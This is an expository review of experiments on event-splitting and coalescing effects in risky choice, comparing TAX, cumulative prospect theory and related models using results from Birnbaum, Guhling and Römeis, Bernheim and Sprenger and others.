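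Birnbaum noticed that the Allais paradox mixes branch independence with coalescing. In 2004 he tested them separately with 350 people. Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom (2008), in *Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability*, repeated the choices with 408 undergraduates. The table shows one of the two series, with the share choosing the riskier gamble and the choice that each theory predicts:

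| Safer gamble | Riskier gamble | 2004 | 2008 | TAX | Cumulative prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% $40, 80% $2 | 10% $98, 90% $2 | 62% | 62% | Riskier | Riskier |
| 10% $40, 10% $40, 80% $2 | 10% $98, 10% $2, 80% $2 | 36% | 45% | Safer | Riskier |
| 10% $40, 80% $40, 10% $40 | 10% $98, 80% $40, 10% $2 | 46% | 43% | Safer | Safer |
| 80% $98, 10% $40, 10% $40 | 80% $98, 10% $98, 10% $2 | 57% | 55% | Riskier | Safer |
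| 80% $98, 20% $40 | 90% $98, 10% $2 | 22% | 11% | Safer | Safer |

The share of people choosing the riskier gamble falls from the first row to the last, which is the Allais paradox. It drops sharply between the first and second rows, which differ only in that branches are split, and again between the fourth and fifth, which differ only in that branches are merged. The three middle rows differ only in the prize on the shared 80% branch. As that prize rises from $2 to $98, more people choose the riskier gamble, which is the opposite of what the Allais paradox requires. In this series, coalescing failures therefore produce the whole paradox and outweigh the smaller, opposite effect of the shared prize.

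That smaller influence is the main evidence that an outcome's rank affects its weight. Separate weighting and prospective reference theory predict no change across the middle rows, and standard cumulative prospect theory predicts a fall. Cumulative prospect theory could produce the rise if its weighting function had the opposite curvature, but it would then no longer explain the Allais paradox. Birnbaum and Navarrete had found an effect in the same direction in 1998, with 579 switches in the direction TAX predicts and 315 in the other.

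The pattern is less clear in the other series. TAX predicts that most people will take the safer gamble in one of the split choices, and 52% did so in 2004, but only 27% in 2008. In 2008, the change between the split choices with the lowest and highest shared prizes, from 73% to 78%, was not significant. TAX has the better record in these data, but its advantage over simpler models that allow splitting effects rests on shifts much smaller than the splitting effects themselves.

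### Defences of prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman could keep combination by blaming the framing of events for the failures of dominance. In their marble problem, colours made the worse box look better and merging changed the branches at the same time. Birnbaum varied the two factors separately with 157 undergraduates, using the same marble colours in both urns or different ones. The table shows how often they chose the worse gamble:

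| | Merged branches | Split branches |
|---|---|---|
| Same colours | 74.6% | 14.6% |
| Different colours | 74.1% | 16.6% |

The colours made almost no difference. Another editing explanation is that splitting exposes a part that both gambles share, so people cancel it and then choose consistently. Weber tested this with 174 undergraduates, using a series of choices for each pair of gambles to find the top prize that made the riskier gamble as attractive as the safer one, whose prize was $25,000. Without splits, people showed the Allais paradox, requiring a top prize that was $14,866 higher on average when the safer option was certain.

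A split that made the shared 89% chance of nothing easy to see reduced the difference to $2,498. The difference was −$2,438 with another split, which hid the shared chance by listing the riskier gamble's chances as 10%, 45% and 45% and the safer gamble's as 5%, 6% and 89%. Neither figure differed significantly from zero, so splitting removed the paradox even when it hid the shared chance.

Random error is a weaker defence of prospect theory. If everyone truly preferred the better gamble, occasional mistakes could push the share choosing the worse one towards 50%, but not reliably above it. Birnbaum also fitted a model in which each person has a true preference and some chance of answering against it. In one control group, 70 of 158 people chose the worse gamble in both merged pairs. The estimated error rate was 23%, and an estimated 72% of the group truly preferred the worse gambles.

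Most choices in the merged form still went to the worse gamble when Birnbaum used pie charts, numbers of tickets and lists of individual prizes, which might have made the probabilities easier to add. When he stated the chance of winning each amount or more, which is the quantity that cumulative prospect theory uses, 83% chose the worse gamble, compared with 62% with an ordinary text display. Johnson and Longbottom were confident that they could design a clearer display, and Birnbaum and colleagues tested their bar charts and vertical lists. With these displays, between 72% and 86% of participants chose the worse gamble in the merged form, compared with between 11% and 16% in the split form.

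Weber offers the most promising defence of cumulative prospect theory. People may follow a simple rule, that more ways to win are good and more ways to lose are bad, without making the calculation the theory describes. The rule fits the dominance results well. In the three-branch versions, the worse gamble has two large prizes and the better gamble has only one, while in the four-branch versions each gamble has two. But if this defence is right, cumulative prospect theory does not describe choices in which such a count favours one gamble.

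One of Birnbaum's displays is some evidence against the rule. It listed 20 tickets for each gamble, with no more than ten on a line, which split the large $96 branch in both gambles. The worse gamble still had three lines with large prizes, against two for the better gamble. TAX predicts that the worse gamble's advantage shrinks from $17.3 to $4.5, and the share choosing it did fall, to 53%. But a rule based on the proportion of winning lines could also explain a smaller effect.

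A defender of cumulative prospect theory could also argue that dominance and shared branches prompt people to use special rules. In *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, Birnbaum (2008) gave 167 undergraduates choices with neither feature. In one example, the riskier gamble had 60 tickets for $92, 10 for $90 and 30 for $7, and the safer one had 80 for $66, 10 for $8 and 10 for $7. In a second choice, the riskier gamble was better, with 70 tickets for $92, 20 for $8 and 10 for $7, and the safer one was worse, with 70 for $66, 10 for $63 and 20 for $7. Under cumulative prospect theory, anyone who takes the riskier gamble in the first choice must take it in the second. TAX predicts a switch to the safer one, because its upper prize is now split into two branches ($66 and $63) and the riskier gamble's has only one.

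The results went against cumulative prospect theory, but TAX was not the only model that predicted the switch. Jonathan Leland predicted it before seeing the data, using a model in which people ignore differences between similar prizes and base their choice on differences between dissimilar ones. If $92 and $66 seem similar, the difference between $90 and $8 decides the first choice and the difference between $63 and $8 decides the second. Counting large prizes predicts the same choices. Kellen (2020) mentions another alternative to prospect theory, an extension of decision field theory, which treats a choice as the result of preferences that build up over time.

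## How reliably does the effect replicate, and what changes its size?

Several theories predict that a prize gains weight when it appears on two branches instead of one, but there was little evidence on whether a third or fourth branch adds anything. Guhling and Römeis tested this in September 2024 with a preregistered experiment on the recruitment platform Prolific. Each of their 400 participants chose between two gambles 24 times, in four versions of six problems, so the same people answered the split and unsplit versions. The gambles appeared in a matrix whose column widths matched the probabilities, and a computer picked one choice per person to pay out.

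In one problem, a gamble paid £9 with a 70% chance and its rival paid £25 with the remaining 30% chance. The split versions divided the 70% column into 40 and 30, then into 20, 20 and 30, and finally into 20, 20, 15 and 15. A second problem set a 60% chance of £6, in the right-hand column, against a 40% chance of £10. The table gives the share of people who chose the gamble with the split prize:

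| | Unsplit | One split | Two splits | Three splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £9 gamble, against £25 | 57.3% | 72.5% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| £6 gamble, against £10 | 50.8% | 72.5% | 79.0% | 82.3% |

The first split had by far the largest effect, raising the share of people who chose the gamble with the split prize by 15 to 25 percentage points in all six problems. In two of them, it moved people towards the gamble with the lower average payoff. A second split added about six points, and a third added so little that chance could explain it. Prospective reference theory predicts this flattening because the prize fills one column of two, then two of three, three of four and four of five, so its share of the columns grows by less with each split. There was also less room for a further rise once about four in five people were choosing the gamble.

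### Where the pieces go

The position of the extra column created by splitting seems to matter. In three problems, Guhling and Römeis compared a split that kept the two pieces side by side with one that moved a piece to the far right, past the rival gamble's winning column. The move lowered the share choosing the split gamble by 1.5, 7.5 and 4.3 percentage points. Only the 7.5-point drop, in the problem where the larger piece moved, was statistically significant at the 5% level. Even after the move, each split gamble was at least 15 points more popular than its unsplit version.

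Guhling and Römeis suggest that people read the matrix from left to right and give more weight to what they see first. Their model extends prospective reference theory by replacing the stated probability with a weight that depends on position. Column s has the weight

γt(s)/T + (1 − γ)/n

Here n is the number of columns, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much position counts. If two columns are equally wide, the one further left has the higher t. T is the sum of t over all columns. Cutting a column into adjacent pieces leaves its total t unchanged, so a plain split changes the outcome's weight only through the second term.

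For the £8 gamble and its £12 rival, suppose that γ = 0.3 and that t is (1 − a)² − (1 − b)² for a column running from a to b, as fractions of the matrix's width. With the £8 on tickets 1 to 60, its weight is 0.60. Splitting that column into two adjacent halves raises the weight to 0.72. Moving one half to tickets 71 to 100, which pushes the £12 to tickets 31 to 70, lowers the weight of the £8 to 0.65. With a high enough γ, the move would cancel the increase from the split.

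More splitting can come with a smaller effect. In the sixth problem, one plain split raised the share from 50.3% to 75.0%. The share was 80.8% with two splits and one piece moved right, but 75.5% with three splits and two pieces moved.

The left-to-right explanation is still partly conjecture. Guhling and Römeis did not track eye movements, and swapping two whole columns changed choices by less than 5 points, with no difference significant at the 5% level. They estimate by regression that the effect weakens by about 9 points, but this estimate applies to people who changed their choice and assumes that the entire split event moves, which did not happen in any version they tested. Moving a piece also separates two equal prizes, which may make the repetition less noticeable. Testing a move to the left would help distinguish these explanations, because the model predicts a stronger effect, but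 the experiment included only moves to the right.

### Repeated prizes or repeated zeros

In his 2001 experiment, Humphrey tested his suspicion that people avoid repeated zeros. When he controlled for the zeros, he still found splitting effects, but less generally.

Guhling and Römeis replaced the zeros with £2 in one of their problems. One gamble offered a 55% chance of £10 and otherwise £2, and the other offered a 45% chance of £13 and otherwise £2. Splitting the £10 column raised the share of choices for that gamble from 48.8% to 71.5%, an increase within the range for the five problems with zeros. A large effect therefore doesn't require a special dislike of winning nothing. The increase might still reflect a dislike of seeing any low payoff twice, because the split also put the other gamble's £2 in two columns.

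*Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum, 2025) includes a comparison that avoids this problem. It asked 401 people to compare two identical gambles, each with 18 tickets for £96, one for £14 and one for £12. One gamble listed the £96 tickets together, and the other split them into 17 and 1. Neither listed a low payoff twice, and participants could say that they were indifferent. Only 132 did so, while 214 preferred the split listing and 55 the merged one, so repeating a good prize made a gamble more attractive, at least for these participants.

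The same people also said which gamble was more likely to give a better outcome. 200 chose the split listing, 39 chose the merged one, and 162 called them equally likely. This makes it harder to separate decision weights from beliefs, since many people seem to have misjudged odds they had been shown. But participants mostly gave the same answer to both questions, so some may have been restating their preference.

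### Experience and training

Guhling and Römeis cite three studies as evidence that learning about probabilities and repeating judgments can weaken the effect: Humphrey's *Probability Learning, Event-Splitting Effects and the Economic Theory of Choice* (1999) and *Does Learning Diminish Violations of Independence, Coalescing and Monotonicity?* (2006), and Birnbaum and Schmidt's *The Impact of Learning by Thought on Violations of Independence and Coalescing* (2015). A weaker effect could still be large, and the 2025 study shows that a substantial effect can remain after direct instruction.

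That study grew out of a disagreement among its collaborators, some of whom expected people to stop choosing stochastically dominated gambles once they learned to split the branches themselves. In the first experiment, the worse gamble had 17 tickets for £96, one for £90 and two for £12, and the better one was the £96, £14 and £12 gamble described above. Before training, 68% chose the worse gamble in this pair and 71% did in a similar one. When a separate group saw the first pair with matching branches, only 18% chose the worse gamble.

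During training, participants switched back and forth at least six times between the merged and split displays of a pair of gambles, while lines appeared and faded to mark the branches. They were instructed to compare the two gambles ticket by ticket. Of the 687 people trained, 70% chose the worse gamble before training, 33% during it and 59% afterwards. Most people could apparently see which gamble was better while the animation was available, but many went back to the worse one afterwards.

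A second experiment, with 1,998 new participants, tested whether the 11-point improvement was real. In a control group that only waited 20 seconds between choices, the rate barely changed, from 65.4% to 66.2%. With training, it fell from 69.7% to 59.2%. An analysis using Birnbaum's model of random error also indicated that the improvement came from a change in preferences.

The experiment ruled out indifference and sticking to an earlier answer as simple explanations for the remaining mistakes. When participants could say they were indifferent between the better and worse gambles, only 17 of 401 did so before training. Among those who made no choice before training, 56% still chose the worse gamble afterwards.

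Training also helped people recognise that the two identical gambles were equivalent, but again only partly. The number who were indifferent rose from 132 to 187. Of the 214 who still had a preference, 180 preferred the split listing. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues could not tell whether people had failed to learn the equivalence or had learned it but not applied it. The more often people switched displays, the fewer mistakes they made afterwards, but those who switched more may have been more careful to begin with.

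### A valuation task without the usual effect

In *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) found a different pattern when they measured certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people consider equal in value to a gamble. One of their gambles paid $30 with a 40% chance and $20 with a 60% chance. They also listed the $20 as two 30% chances and, in other versions, made those two prizes slightly different, for example $19.50 and $20.50.

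The theories make quite different predictions for these three versions. The table values money at face value and uses Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weighting function for the first two theories and Birnbaum's usual settings for TAX:

| | $20 on one branch | $20 on two branches | $19.50 and $20.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weighting | $20.58 | $23.84 | $23.84 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | $23.70 | $23.70 | $23.55 |
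| TAX | $22.86 | $21.90 | $21.82 |

If people combine identical prizes before weighting each prize separately, the middle figure becomes $20.58, but the last one stays at $23.84 because the two prizes are no longer identical.

According to Dong and Mononen, the first two versions had essentially the same certainty equivalents. Moving the prizes 50 cents to either side of $20 lowered the average certainty equivalent by $0.47 (standard error $0.11). Larger gaps, of up to $3 on either side, made little further difference.

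None of the three theories fits all of these results. Separate weighting predicts that certainty equivalents rise by more than $3 where they actually fell. Cumulative prospect theory correctly predicts no change from an exact split, but it also predicts a steady decline as the prizes move apart, reaching about 90 cents at the widest gap. TAX predicts a fall when the prizes differ, but it also predicts a fall of almost a dollar when they are identical. When Bernheim and Sprenger divided the higher prize into two slightly different ones, they found a smaller fall, whereas TAX predicts a rise.

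Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people weight probabilities as in original prospect theory but also dislike complexity, so they prefer gambles with fewer outcomes because these are easier to understand. Dong and Mononen express a similar idea as a penalty that depends on the number of distinct prizes. An exact split therefore adds no penalty, whereas changing the prizes to $19.50 and $20.50 does, and moving them further apart adds no more. Using Bernheim and Sprenger's estimate of how people value money, the gap between the prizes accounts for less than one cent of the $0.47, and the added penalty accounts for the rest.

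This account fits the valuations well, but it cannot explain the choices that Guhling and Römeis observed, because their split prizes were identical. Applying the cost to every listed branch would not solve the problem. The account would then predict that people prefer the merged version of a gamble, but most of those with a preference chose the split version.

Bernheim and Sprenger's main experiment also tested whether a prize's rank affects its weight. They raised one prize in a three-prize gamble by a fixed amount and measured how far a second prize had to fall to offset the increase. They then lowered the third prize from above the first to below it, which changed the first prize's rank. Conventional settings for cumulative prospect theory implied that the compensating reduction should change by between 22% and 46%, but it changed by 3% at most. The result also conflicts with TAX, whose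 usual settings imply that the relative weight of the first two prizes changes by more than half if the third prize has a 40% chance and the others 30% each. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, disputes both their results and their claims to novelty.

### Mixed results with generated outcomes

*Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (Spicer, Li and colleagues, 2026) included a small splitting test in two online experiments. Participants spent two minutes typing possible outcomes of two gambles, as if playing them repeatedly, and then chose between the gambles. In one pair, they could choose a certain £16 or a gamble with a 40% chance of £50 and a 60% chance of £1. Another pair replaced the 40% chance of £50 with a 10% chance of £44, a 10% chance of £48 and a 20% chance of £50.

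| | Chose the gamble with £50 on one branch | Chose the gamble with three high prizes |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, after typing outcomes | 45.1% | 29.4% |
| Second experiment, before typing outcomes | 23.9% | 47.8% |
| Second experiment, after typing outcomes | 41.3% | 41.3% |

Only the middle row shows the expected splitting effect. The test is weak evidence for or against the effect, because the experiments had only 51 and 46 participants left after exclusions. The new prizes also lowered the gamble's average payoff by 80p, so the test did not measure the effect of splitting alone.

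Judging by the outcomes people typed, splitting could work by making a prize come to mind more often. People typed rare outcomes too often and common ones too seldom. On the line that Spicer and colleagues fitted to their first experiment, a 40% outcome would make up about 38% of the responses, but if it were split into outcomes with chances of 10%, 10% and 20%, these would together make up about 50%. However, the expected effect did not appear in either set of choices that followed the typing, so this mechanism remains a conjecture.

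### Choice, valuation or display?

None of these experiments asked the same people both to choose between split gambles and to value them, so any explanation of the disagreement is conjecture. Choosing may encourage people to count, because when two gambles are side by side they can see which has more lines with a good prize, as in the simple rule that Weber proposed. People who compare a single gamble with a sure amount have no second list of prizes to compare it with.

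The results could also differ because the experimenters split different prizes. Guhling and Römeis divided the best prize of a gamble. Separate weighting and averaging both predict that this raises the gamble's value. Bernheim and Sprenger's exact split divided the lower prize, for which the two processes predict opposite changes. A mixture of the processes could leave the certainty equivalent almost unchanged, but it would not explain why separating the higher prize also lowered the certainty equivalent.

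The way gambles are displayed does not fully explain the effect. A matrix usually repeats payoffs in both gambles, and position can change the size of the effect, but people also preferred the split version when two gambles were identical except for an extra branch in one. The effect can also reverse in choice tasks, as it did in Loewenfeld and Zheng's experiment with skewed gambles.
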